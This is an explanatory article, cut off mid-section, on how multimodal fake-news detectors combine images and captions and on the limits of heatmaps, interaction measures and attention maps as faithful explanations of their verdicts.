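# Explaining image-and-text fake-news detectors with heatmaps and image-text alignment

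## How an image-and-text detector works and what explaining it means

An image-and-text fake-news detector is a classifier that takes a post's picture and text together and returns a verdict such as real or fake, usually as a probability. Researchers call each kind of input a modality and the field multimodal fake-news detection. Most detectors are neural networks that learn from thousands of labelled posts which pictures and wordings tend to go with each label. Nobody writes the rules down, so a moderator who sees "fake, 88%" doesn't learn why. Researchers have proposed many kinds of explanation, including heatmaps that colour the words and image regions that mattered, scores for how well the picture and text match, and written justifications. But an explanation can look right even when the reason it gives had no effect on the verdict.

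### The kinds of fake post and how common they are

*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts multimodal misinformation by where the falsehood lies. The text may be false, with a picture added to make the claim more convincing. The picture may be edited or AI-generated, while the text is accurate. Or the text may be accurate and the picture genuine, but the two mislead when combined. The usual example of such a mismatch is the out-of-context image, an unaltered photograph with a caption about another event, place or time.

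Suppose somebody posts an old photograph of a flooded street with a caption announcing this morning's flood in another city. The photograph is genuine, and there may have been a flood in that city this morning, but the post is false because the picture shows a different flood. Real cases look much like this one. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a post with the words "Yemen is READY!" over a picture of a Houthi military parade from September 2023, which recirculated in 2025 as if it were new.

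Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, manually examined 9,255 real-world claims collected from fact-checks. They found that 28.68% either contained images, video or audio or needed them for checking. Images accounted for 20.07% of all claims, video for 8.06% and audio for 0.55%.

Borenstein and colleagues provide the best recent count of the roles images play in misleading posts. They collected 26,979 Twitter/X posts with images, in seven languages, to which users had attached a Community Note (a correction that other users write and rate). The most common mechanism, with over 7,000 posts, was the slanted image, which gives a biased or exaggerated impression of the facts. Next came decorative images, which play no part in the deception, and then mismatches, such as the flood photograph. Wholly fake images (AI-generated, forged or staged) were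 about as common as manipulated ones. In a second set, of 3,629 cases from professional fact-checkers, mismatches were the most common. Part of this difference arises because the researchers took only cases in which the image played an active role from the fact-checkers' set, which removed most of the decorative images.

These counts are rough, so small differences between them mean little. A vision-language model assigned the categories, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, they judged 79.3% of its labels correct. The categories are also hard for people to apply, as two experts picked the same mechanism for 65.2% of the posts they both labelled. Still, the slanted image, the most common mechanism on X, has no counterpart among the twelve forgery types on which Liu and colleagues test detectors.

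### One post through a detector

A detector usually has an encoder for each modality, a fusion component that combines the encoders' outputs, and a classifier at the end. *IMEX-FND* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent detector with a fairly typical outline, so we can use it to show how a detector processes the flood post.

The detector splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, up to a limit of 197. A text encoder of the BERT family (language models pretrained on large amounts of text) turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The detector also shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A patch may show part of a shop sign or only brown water. An image encoder produces an embedding for each patch.

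Alongside these two encoders, Miao and colleagues run the post through CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web so that matching pictures and texts get similar embeddings. CLIP adds information about how the photograph and caption relate.

Then comes fusion. Trained layers boil the post down to three lists of 320 numbers each: $t$ for the text, $v$ for the image and $m$ for the combined stream built around CLIP. A further module reads all three and computes another list, $z_{\text{int}}$, meant to capture how they interact. The detector blends everything into a single list $z$, and a small classifier network $C$ turns that into one score, which a squashing function maps to a probability:

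$$z = 0.7\,(t + v + m) + 0.3\,z_{\text{int}}, \qquad p_{\text{fake}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C(z)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the probability moves towards 1 on posts labelled fake and towards 0 on posts labelled real. Miao and colleagues leave the pretrained encoders unchanged and train only the parts after them. Other detectors are fully end-to-end, so training adjusts their encoders as well.

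By the last step, the flood post consists of 320 numbers, none of which stands for "this photograph is old". (The fusion module also outputs five weights per post, intended to show how text and image were combined. A plain fused detector has no such output.) The input did not give the photograph's date either. A fact-checker would find the earlier publication with a reverse image search, but a detector given only the post has to rely on indirect clues. It might use shop signs in the wrong language, or a caption style that often accompanied fakes in the training data. If it classifies the flood post correctly, it has used clues of this kind, and an explanation should show which ones.

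A detector's results also depend on when it combines the image and text. Abdali, Shaham and Krishnamachari (2022), in *Multi-modal Misinformation Detection*, distinguish early fusion, which joins the features before classification, from late fusion, which classifies each modality separately and merges the results with a rule such as averaging. Late fusion is easier to build, but it is close to useless for the flood post. The text classifier gives the unremarkable caption a low score and the image classifier gives the real photograph a low score, so the average is also low.

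### Where the labels come from

A detector learns to predict whatever its training labels record, and the four datasets that come up most often were labeled in very different ways.

The Weibo dataset comes from *Multimodal Fusion with Recurrent Neural Networks for Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2017) and contains posts from the Chinese platform of the same name. According to *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019), its 4,749 fake posts date from May 2012 to January 2016 and come from the platform's official rumour-debunking system, while the Xinhua News Agency verified its 4,779 real posts.

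Fakeddit is far larger. In *r/Fakeddit*, Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) gathered over a million submissions from 22 subreddits (Reddit's themed forums), about 683,000 of which have both text and an image. The researchers gave each post the label of its forum, so everything from a satire forum counts as satire. When two of them sorted 150 posts by hand into the six classes, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

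*NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) labels each image-caption pair according to how the pair was made. It takes captions and photographs from four news organisations and uses every caption twice, once with its own photograph and once with a similar-looking one from another event at least 30 days apart. One of the automatic matches, almost identical to the flood example, puts a picture of flooding in New York under a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami.

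MMFakeBench is a test set of 11,000 image-text pairs assembled from older datasets and AI generators. Of these pairs, 30% have false text, 10% have a false image, 30% have an image and text that don't match, and 30% are real. Here too, each pair's label comes from its source or from how Liu and colleagues built the pair.

Success on one of these datasets carries over poorly to another. BMR, a fused detector from 2023, scores 91.6% on Weibo in the comparison by Miao and colleagues, but *ReVR* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.3% for it on MMFakeBench. Since 70% of MMFakeBench is fake, answering "fake" every time would score higher, assuming the test portion used in *ReVR* keeps the benchmark's proportions.

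Labels can also leak into a detector's input. Before releasing Fakeddit, Nakamura and colleagues deleted words such as "PsBattle" and "colorized" from the titles because they reveal which forum a post came from, and the forum determines the label. A cue that predicts the label but has no bearing on whether the post is true is called a shortcut. Other datasets have subtler shortcuts, some of which let a detector do well using only the text or only the image.

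### From fused encoders to large vision-language models

The 2017 paper behind the Weibo dataset combined text and image in a neural network. Researchers have since adopted better pretrained encoders and more elaborate fusion methods, and new detectors of this kind are still appearing. The larger change is the use of large vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input and answer in text. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of using them. Researchers can prompt the model without changing it, train some or all of its parameters on labelled posts, or have it check a post in explicit steps. The third approach sometimes uses several agents that divide up the work of gathering evidence and looking for contradictions.

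The results favour the newer models, but less clearly than the phrase "paradigm shift" suggests. On MMFakeBench, Tan and colleagues report 52% to 56% accuracy for three older detectors, including BMR. Two general models do better: GPT-5, from 2025, reaches 58.8%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, from February 2026, reaches 72.5%. But C3N and MGCA, two 2025 detectors trained specifically for the task, score slightly higher than Qwen3.5-Plus, at 73.6% and 74.1%. The researchers' own system scores highest, at 83.0%. It prompts Qwen3.5-Plus with a library of recurring verification questions and trains small networks on the answers.

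Moving from fused detectors to large vision-language models changes explanation more than it changes accuracy. With a fused detector, someone has to compute an explanation from the network's internals or by experimenting on its input, whereas a large vision-language model writes out a reason when prompted. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, warn that such explanations often sound convincing but may not reflect what drove the answer.

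### What counts as an explanation

Akhtar and colleagues group the justifications that accompany a multimodal fact-check into three forms, any of which could in principle apply to the flood post.

- Highlighting the misleading part of the input. A heatmap, which is a picture of importance scores laid over image patches or words, might mark a street sign in the photograph and the words "this morning" in the caption.
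- Highlighting the evidence. The system shows the older article in which the same photograph appeared, with its date marked.
- Writing a justification in ordinary language, as human fact-checkers do: the picture is several years old and comes from somewhere else.

A system can highlight evidence only if it retrieves some. The detector that scored the flood post used only the post's pixels and words and did not have the older article, so it can offer only a marked-up input or a written explanation. Any explanation that discussed the photograph's true date would need a source other than the post.

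The term "highlighting" is also ambiguous. Akhtar and colleagues describe it in one place as identifying which part of the input is misleading, and in another as marking the parts that contribute to the model's result. A journalist who knew nothing about neural networks could work out which part of the flood post is misleading, but finding which part raised the detector's score from −1 to 2 requires examining the detector. The two parts can coincide, and ideally they mostly do in a good detector, but this needs checking.

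*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In practice, a faithful explanation shows what the output depends on.

A heatmap can be faithful to a detector and still look wrong to readers, as Fakeddit illustrates. Suppose Nakamura and colleagues had left "PsBattle" in the titles, and a detector had learned to classify posts by that word alone. A heatmap that highlighted "PsBattle" and nothing in the picture would strike most readers as broken, but it would be faithful, and useful because it would expose the shortcut. A heatmap that highlighted the faces and objects in the picture would look like careful visual analysis but misrepresent how the detector made its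 decision.

Asking people about a heatmap, or testing whether it helps them, can't show whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the program because they trust the nicer-looking maps, even though none of the maps has any connection to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people can only rate how convincing an explanation is. If they already understood the model, they would not need an explanation.

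It is less clear what should replace human judgement. Nobody can directly observe a network's reasoning to compare an explanation with it, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that an explanation always simplifies the network, so every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They think it makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

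## Why two inputs are harder to explain than one

A detector that reads only captions might give "SHOCKING flood hits the city" a score of 2. An explanation method then divides that score among the words: 1.5 for "SHOCKING", 0.4 for "flood" and 0.1 for the rest. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call such numbers additive feature attributions. They add up to the difference between the detector's output for this input and its output for a reference input, such as an empty caption. The attributions are a simplification, since words also affect one another ("not" can reverse a whole sentence), but they still show the reader that "SHOCKING" contributed most of the score.

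When the post also has a photograph, the obvious extension is to draw a second heatmap over the image patches. This works well for a detector that adds up suspicious words and suspicious patches, but it fails if the verdict depends on whether the caption and photograph match.

### A detector that only compares places

Suppose every post names place A or B, and its photograph shows A or B. The detector outputs 1 (fake) when the two places differ and 0 (real) when they match. All four combinations are equally common.

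| | Photograph of A | Photograph of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text names A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Text names B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whichever place the text names, the average score is 0.5, and the same goes for the photograph. Neither input has any effect alone.

Hessel and Lee (2020) generalize this calculation in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* They call a model additive if its score splits into a text part and an image part, $f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$, and interactive if it doesn't. The place detector can't be additive. If it were, the two matched posts would require $f_T(A)+f_V(A)=0$ and $f_T(B)+f_V(B)=0$, so the four numbers would sum to 0, but the two mismatched posts would require the same numbers to sum to 2.

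The closest additive approximation takes the text's average score over all photographs, adds the photograph's average over all texts, and subtracts the overall average $\mu$:

$$\hat f(t,v) = \mathbb{E}_{v'}[f(t,v')] + \mathbb{E}_{t'}[f(t',v)] - \mu = 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

The approximation gives every post 0.5, so it can't distinguish matched posts from mismatched ones. It omits the interaction, the part of a verdict that depends on the image and text together rather than on either alone. The interaction is +0.5 for mismatched posts and −0.5 for matched ones, and it accounts for all the variation in the detector's scores.

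Suppose a post has a photograph of A and a text that names B, and its score is 1. To explain that score, Merrick and Taly's simplest calculation starts from a single reference input and replaces its parts with the post's.

- Against the reference (A, A), a photograph of A with a text about A, the score starts at 0. Changing the text to B raises it to 1. The photograph is already the right one, so the text gets all the credit.
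- Against the reference (B, B), the score also starts at 0. This time the text is already right and changing the photograph raises the score to 1, so the photograph gets all the credit.

Both calculations are correct. Merrick and Taly point out that an attribution explains a prediction in contrast to a reference, and the two calculations make different contrasts.

Averaging over references doesn't fix the heatmaps. If all four posts serve as references in turn and any joint effect is split equally, as in Shapley-based measures, the text and the photograph get 0.25 each. A second detector that never compares the text with the photograph can give the same result. It starts at 0.5, adds 0.25 if the text names B and subtracts 0.25 if it names A, then adds 0.25 for a photograph of A and subtracts 0.25 for a photograph of B. It also gives our post a score of 1, with the same credit for each input.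 The two detectors would produce identical heatmaps for this post, yet they give opposite verdicts on a post with text A and photograph B. Two separate heatmaps can't express a mismatch, because a mismatch is a relation between a word and part of a picture, and each heatmap scores parts of only one input.

A grid with one cell for every patch-word pair does have a place for it. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, compute such a grid from the quantity

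$$\Delta = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{patch only}) - v(\text{word only}) + v(\text{neither}),$$

where $v$ is the model's score, averaged over many choices of which other patches and words stay visible. If we treat the whole photograph as one patch and the text as one word, and take the reversed post (text A, photograph B) as "neither", the place detector gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. The detector that only adds gives $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$. So the grid separates two detectors that the heatmaps could not.

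Interactions between image patches and words are harder to read than a heatmap of one input. Wang and Wang divide each image into 49 patches, so a 20-word caption produces 980 numbers, which they display one word at a time or averaged over words. The sign of an interaction is also ambiguous. When they paired photographs with wrong captions, the interactions over the true object turned negative, as one would hope. But by their definition a negative value can indicate either conflict or redundancy, so the sign alone doesn't show whether a photograph contradicts the caption or repeats it, which is an important difference for a fake-news detector.

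### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Most posts fall somewhere between a pure mismatch and a falsehood in one modality. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use a decomposition from information theory to describe the range. They measure how much the inputs reveal about the label in bits, where one bit settles a fair yes-or-no question, and split the total into four parts:

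$$I(X_{\text{text}}, X_{\text{image}}; Y) = R + U_{\text{text}} + U_{\text{image}} + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either input provides on its own. For example, if a post claims that a dragon has landed on the Eiffel Tower and shows an obvious montage of the dragon, either the caption or the picture would be enough to show that the post is fake.

$U$ is unique information, which only one input provides. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post with the text "Adolf Hitler comes back to life", which is false whatever picture accompanies it. Its image example is an impossibly fat cat.

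$S$ is synergistic information, which comes only from the image and text together. The old flood photograph with the caption about this morning's flood is an example, as long as something in the picture reveals that it shows another city.

To isolate synergy, Liang and colleagues suppose that we know how texts relate to labels and how images relate to labels, but not which text goes with which image. Many joint distributions $q$ fit that knowledge. Synergy is the actual information $I_p$ minus the information under whichever of these distributions reveals least:

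$$S = I_p(X_{\text{text}}, X_{\text{image}}; Y) - \min_q I_q(X_{\text{text}}, X_{\text{image}}; Y)$$

In the place example, each input alone is unrelated to the label, so the distributions that fit include one where the label is a coin toss independent of both inputs. The inputs carry no information about the label in that distribution, so the full one bit of information is synergy. The NewsCLIPpings dataset comes close to this case because its paired captions alone carry no information about the label, which makes both $R$ and $U_{\text{text}}$ zero.

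Mixtures of redundancy and synergy are more common. Suppose a detector flags a post only if its caption is sensational and its photograph looks edited. Half the posts meet each condition, and the two conditions are independent. For this "and" rule, Liang and colleagues give 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The redundancy arises because either a calm caption or a photograph that looks unedited is enough to rule out a "fake" verdict.

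These quantities describe a whole dataset. For a single post, *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) gives a looser version that compares the predictions from the text alone, the image alone, and both together.

The distinction matters because many explanations work by removing part of the input and measuring how the score changes. If the dragon caption and montage provide redundant information, removing either one leaves the verdict at "fake", so both look irrelevant. If the information is synergistic, removing either one can change the verdict, so both look decisive. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. The performance lost when a modality was missing correlated strongly (0.8) with the unique information the model drew from it. Yet some models that drew almost no unique information from a modality also did much worse without it, and among these the loss correlated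 with synergy (0.73) but not redundancy (0.01). A big drop after removing the image therefore shows that the detector needs the image, but not whether it needs it alone or for comparison with the text.

A detector that could use synergy may not have learned to. Liang and colleagues trained ten kinds of fusion model and found that synergy was the hardest type of information for them to capture. Hessel and Lee replaced trained models' predictions with the closest additive approximation and measured the loss in accuracy. On a visual question-answering dataset designed to require both inputs, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on seven tasks built from ordinary social media posts, such as judging sentiment or predicting popularity, there was often little or no loss. This was true even for models with cross-attention, a fusion layer in which each token of one modality takes a weighted average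 over the tokens of the other. None of the seven tasks was fake-news detection, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a detector compares image and text just because its architecture allows it to.

### Patches, words and fusion

Unlike a word in a caption, an image patch doesn't name what it represents. If a bright patch in the heatmap shows brown water, the reader can't tell whether the detector responded to the water, its colour or the traces of image compression. A decisive detail, such as a street sign, may also be spread over several patches, none of them legible alone.

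There are also far more patches than words. If each of 196 patches has an importance of 0.002 and each of 10 words has 0.03, the image has the larger total, 0.39 to 0.30, but each word matters 15 times as much as each patch. Which input seems more important for the same detector and post therefore depends on whether we sum or average the scores.

Lin and colleagues ran into this problem when they sorted fake-news posts by whether image tokens or text tokens had more influence on a large vision-language model's verdict. When they summed the influence of each modality's tokens, they classed 35% of their Fakeddit posts as dominated by text, 13% as dominated by the image and the rest as balanced. When they averaged it instead, text dominated 99% of posts, and when they used only the most influential token from each modality, text dominated 68%. They chose sums and called the other results highly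 unreasonable. That seems fair, but sums have the opposite weakness of favouring whichever modality has more tokens.

In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in attention, the weight a model gives each token. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, the average text token received about 33 times as much attention as the average image token, but the image tokens together still received 54.4% of the total. Wu and colleagues also fed an audio model the same sound tokens ten times, which added no information, and the per-token advantage of text rose from 1.16 to 8.70. A statement such as "the model relies mostly on text" can therefore depend on how many tokens the other input is divided into.

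Fusion also complicates explanation because it mixes the modalities well before the verdict. After a cross-attention layer, the embedding at the position of the word "morning" can contain information from the photograph, so a heatmap computed from late embeddings may credit the word for something in the picture. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a systematic review of explanations for attention-based models, describes cross-attention layers as hard to interpret and finds that attention-based explanations often miss part of the interaction between modalities. Even when a detector combines the inputs with a simple sum, as Miao and colleagues' does, the effect of one input can depend on the other in the classifier network that follows.

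### No neutral missing image

To measure what the photograph contributed, we would like to know what the detector would output without it. For text, an empty caption is at least a natural candidate. For images, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) notes that pixels can't simply be removed, and that blacking them out may introduce bias. Some vision-language models don't accept a prompt without an image, so *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black picture for its "no image" condition. Lin and colleagues feed in zeros. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) tries several substitutes, including random vectors, the embedding of a repeated space and an all-white picture.

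The choice can change the answer completely. Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, asked models to choose the right sentence out of four ("I prefer mine", "You prefer yours" and so on) for a drawn scene, with a prompt that already contained much of the necessary information. They then took the scene away in three ways:

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
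|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |

Replacing the picture with an unrelated image instead of removing it raises the estimate of how much the picture adds to GPT-4o's accuracy by 43.7 points. For Llama-4-Scout, removing the picture gives the higher estimate, so no substitute consistently lowers accuracy the least.

Fake-news detection makes this worse, because the photograph is part of what the post claims. *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) points out that losing a modality can change whether the remaining content is true. Without its photograph, the flood post only claims that a flood happened, which may well be true, so "real" could be the correct verdict. The score would then fall partly because the claim has changed and partly because an input is missing. A substitute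 photograph can't be neutral either if the detector checks whether image and text match. An unrelated one creates a new mismatch, and a matching one is the (B, B) reference from the place example. A blank image avoids both problems, but few posts in the training data are likely to have had one, so the detector's response to it may mean very little.

### When the deciding fact is in neither input

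*Harmful Visual Content Manipulation Matters in Misinformation Detection Under Multimedia Scenarios* (2026) describes a family of detectors built on the assumption that a post is more likely to be fake if its image and text are inconsistent. But *MOMENTA* (2026) notes that an image and text can agree and still misrepresent the event together.

In a slightly different version of the flood post, the old photograph comes from the same city as this morning's flood. The street signs and the water are right. Only the date is wrong, and neither the photograph nor the caption shows it. The four terms in Liang and colleagues' decomposition cover only the information the inputs contain about the label, so all four, including synergy, may be close to zero for posts like this.

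If a detector still output "fake" and a heatmap highlighted "this morning", a reader would naturally conclude that the detector had detected something wrong with the date, even though it had no way to check the date.

### When one modality settles the case

Much of this difficulty disappears if one input determines the verdict. For the post about Hitler's return, a map of the words may be enough explanation, provided the detector relied on the words. Lin and colleagues had three people label 300 posts from each of two benchmarks. The labelers found that the image alone was enough to classify 15% of the Fakeddit posts and the text alone 10%. On MMFakeBench, the figure was 13% for each. One input was therefore enough for about a quarter of the posts in each benchmark, but the labels record what a person could infer, and a detector may have used something else.

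The evidence conflicts on whether the image or the text matters more to detectors. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) compares many combinations of datasets, fusion methods and classifiers, and finds that removing the image reduced accuracy more than removing the text in 82.4% of comparisons. *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* (2025) concludes that text contributes much more than images. The balance varies with the dataset, and probably with the detector too. On VLDBench, one of the datasets in the 2026 comparison, removing the text lowered accuracy by an average of 3.49 points, against 14.17 for the image. A detector can't compare image and text once the text is removed, so interaction between the two can't have added much to average accuracy there, and a heatmap over the image alone would leave out relatively little. That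 heatmap could still be badly misleading for the minority of posts where the detector did compare the two.

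## Attention maps: what they show and how they are read

Detectors with cross-attention already compute a weight for each pair of word and image patch during classification. These weights link words to parts of the image, as an explanation of a mismatch must. Researchers only have to draw them over the image, which is probably why attention maps are such popular explanations.

### From one word to a map

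Suppose the caption contains the word "flood" and the photograph has only four patches, which show water, a street, a shop sign and the sky. The cross-attention layer multiplies the word's embedding by a trained matrix to get a list of numbers called the query, $q$. It multiplies the embedding of each patch $j$ by two other trained matrices to get a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$. The query and the keys determine how much weight each patch gets, and the layer passes on the values.

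The layer first scores each patch by how well its key fits the query:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. Longer lists tend to give larger products, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ compensates for this. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average the values:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

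For all words at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, this is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. If the four patches score 2, 1, 0 and 0 for "flood", the weights come out as follows:

| | Water | Street | Sign | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s_j$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e^{s_j}$ | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight $a_j$ | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The attention map for "flood" colours the patches by the numbers in the bottom row. Many detectors also run the calculation in the other direction, with queries from the patches and keys and values from the words. This produces a second grid that generally differs from the first.

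Training adjusts the layer's matrices so that the verdicts match the labels, without any data on which patch belongs to which word. A high weight on the water may mean that the layer has learned to connect "flood" with water, or just that weighting this patch helped classify the training posts for some other reason.

### What the weights leave out

The weights add up to 1 even for a word that matches nothing in the picture. If the word "announced" scores 0 on every patch, each of the four patches gets a weight of 0.25. In practice the scores are never exactly equal, but small differences leave the weights nearly equal. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.05, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24.

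But plotting software often stretches the colours so that the lowest weight is darkest and the highest is brightest. On a stretched scale from 0 to 1, the patches for "announced" get 1, 0.49, 0 and 0, and those for "flood" get 1, 0.27, 0 and 0. Both maps show a bright patch of water next to a dimmer street, so a reader would conclude that both words refer to the water.

A fixed colour scale solves that problem but leaves a worse one. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −5, −6, −7 and −7 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1, 0 and 0. A word that fits the water well can therefore have the same map as a word that fits every patch badly but the water least badly. This is a problem for fake-news detection, because we would want to judge a mismatch by how well the best patch fits. The raw scores preserve the difference, but training doesn't guarantee that a low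 score means "not in the picture".

The map also omits the value vectors. If the water's value vector has length 0.1 and the street's has length 1, the water contributes 0.61 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06 to the output and the street contributes 0.22. The brightest patch would then have less influence on the output than the second brightest.

### Combining heads and layers

Real detectors repeat this calculation many times. Each attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies with their own matrices, and most networks stack several layers. *Multimodal Inverse Attention Network with Intrinsic Discriminant Feature Exploitation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two layers of 12 heads to combine image and text, so every word has 24 maps in each direction. Anyone who wants to show a single map has to combine them or choose one.

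Averaging over heads is the simplest option, but it can hide a head that does something specific. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on the shop sign and the other eleven each put 0.02 on it, the average is about 0.09.

The choice of layer can matter even more. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer network to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by replacing the word with a placeholder and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then correlated the ranking of words by importance with the ranking by attention, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. An attention map from this network would therefore be fairly good or useless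 depending on the layer.

The later layers do badly because each position has by then absorbed information from the others. Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the original input. The method first averages the heads in each layer. It then mixes the resulting matrix $W$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$, because each layer adds its output to its input, so a position keeps part of what it already had. Finally it multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

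$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

A hypothetical detector processes words and image patches in one sequence and reads its verdict from a special summary position. In layer 1, the word "morning" puts 0.6 of its attention on the image patch showing a shop sign and 0.4 on itself, while the sign patch and the summary position each attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the summary position puts 0.8 of its attention on "morning" and 0.2 on the sign patch. A map of layer 2 would therefore give the word four times the weight of the sign.

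Rollout halves these weights and adds 0.5 for what each position keeps. After layer 1, the "morning" position therefore consists of 0.7 "morning" and 0.3 sign. In layer 2, the summary position takes 0.4 from the "morning" position and 0.1 directly from the sign. Tracing these weights back to the input gives the word 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the sign 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.22. The remaining 0.5 stays with the summary position. The word and the sign have nearly equal weights because much of what the summary position took from "morning" had come from the picture.

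In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with word importance from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped much less with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that is closer to the text encoders in fake-news detectors. For DistilBERT, Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each word. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention from the last layer and 0.13 for rollout. For the verb network, the correlations with gradients were 0.46 and 0.54, so most of the difference between the two networks was already present in raw attention.

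Rollout still omits the values and everything that happens between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the network's internal states change. Rollout also doesn't explain a particular verdict. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates how much each patch feeds into the summary position, whichever class scores highest. The map of the flood post would be the same for "why fake?" and "why not real?", and a bright patch could have pushed the score either way. Some methods weight attention by gradients to fix this.

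Attention maps for large vision-language models need a further correction. Each token in these models can attend only to earlier ones, so early tokens collect attention from more positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour the start of the sequence unless one adjusts for this. According to *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), these models typically receive the image tokens before the user's question, so an unadjusted map could exaggerate the role of the image.

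### How fake-news researchers read the maps

*ETMA* (Yadav, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) presents attention maps as explanations of individual verdicts. Its detector multiplies text and image embeddings entry by entry, uses the result to compute a score for each image region, and applies softmax to the scores. The paper shows maps for three posts, two fake and one real. Nothing in the picture matches the word "agitators" in one fake post, or the words "election" and "meet" in the other. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the detector called both posts fake because of these mismatches. In the real post, the words "supporters", "protest" and "rally" fit the picture, and Yadav and colleagues take this to be why the detector called it real.

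It is hard to see what map would count against this reading. An election has no standard appearance, and many accurate captions contain words for things that can't be photographed. In the flood post, the map for "flood" would probably highlight the water, so the same reading would make a false post look real. One could test this reading by measuring how closely words match image regions in every test post, then comparing the posts the detector called fake with those it called real. Yadav and colleagues don't report this comparison or any other test of the maps.

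They do test whether the attention block improves accuracy, by removing it and retraining:

| Dataset | Full detector | Without image-text attention | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 93% | 80% | 83% |
| Jruvika | 97% | 85% | 83% |
| Pontes | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| Risdal | 95% | 87% | 86% |

The block clearly helps, but the version given only the image already classifies 83% to 87% of posts correctly, so on these datasets a detector can classify most posts without comparing the image with the text. The pictures alone may have been enough to identify the two fake examples, in which case the missing "agitators" would be irrelevant.

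These maps may also exaggerate the differences between regions. Yadav and colleagues pass the scores through a function they write as σ before the softmax. If σ is the usual sigmoid, with outputs between 0 and 1, no region can get more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another. The weights would then be fairly even across the picture, and any strong contrast in the map would come from the colour scale.

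Zhang and colleagues start from a different worry. Cross-attention gives the most weight to whatever is similar, so they think it can lead a detector to overlook contradictions and learn a false consistency. They therefore add a second set of weights, which they call inverse attention:

$$a^{\text{inv}} = \text{softmax}(A - a)$$

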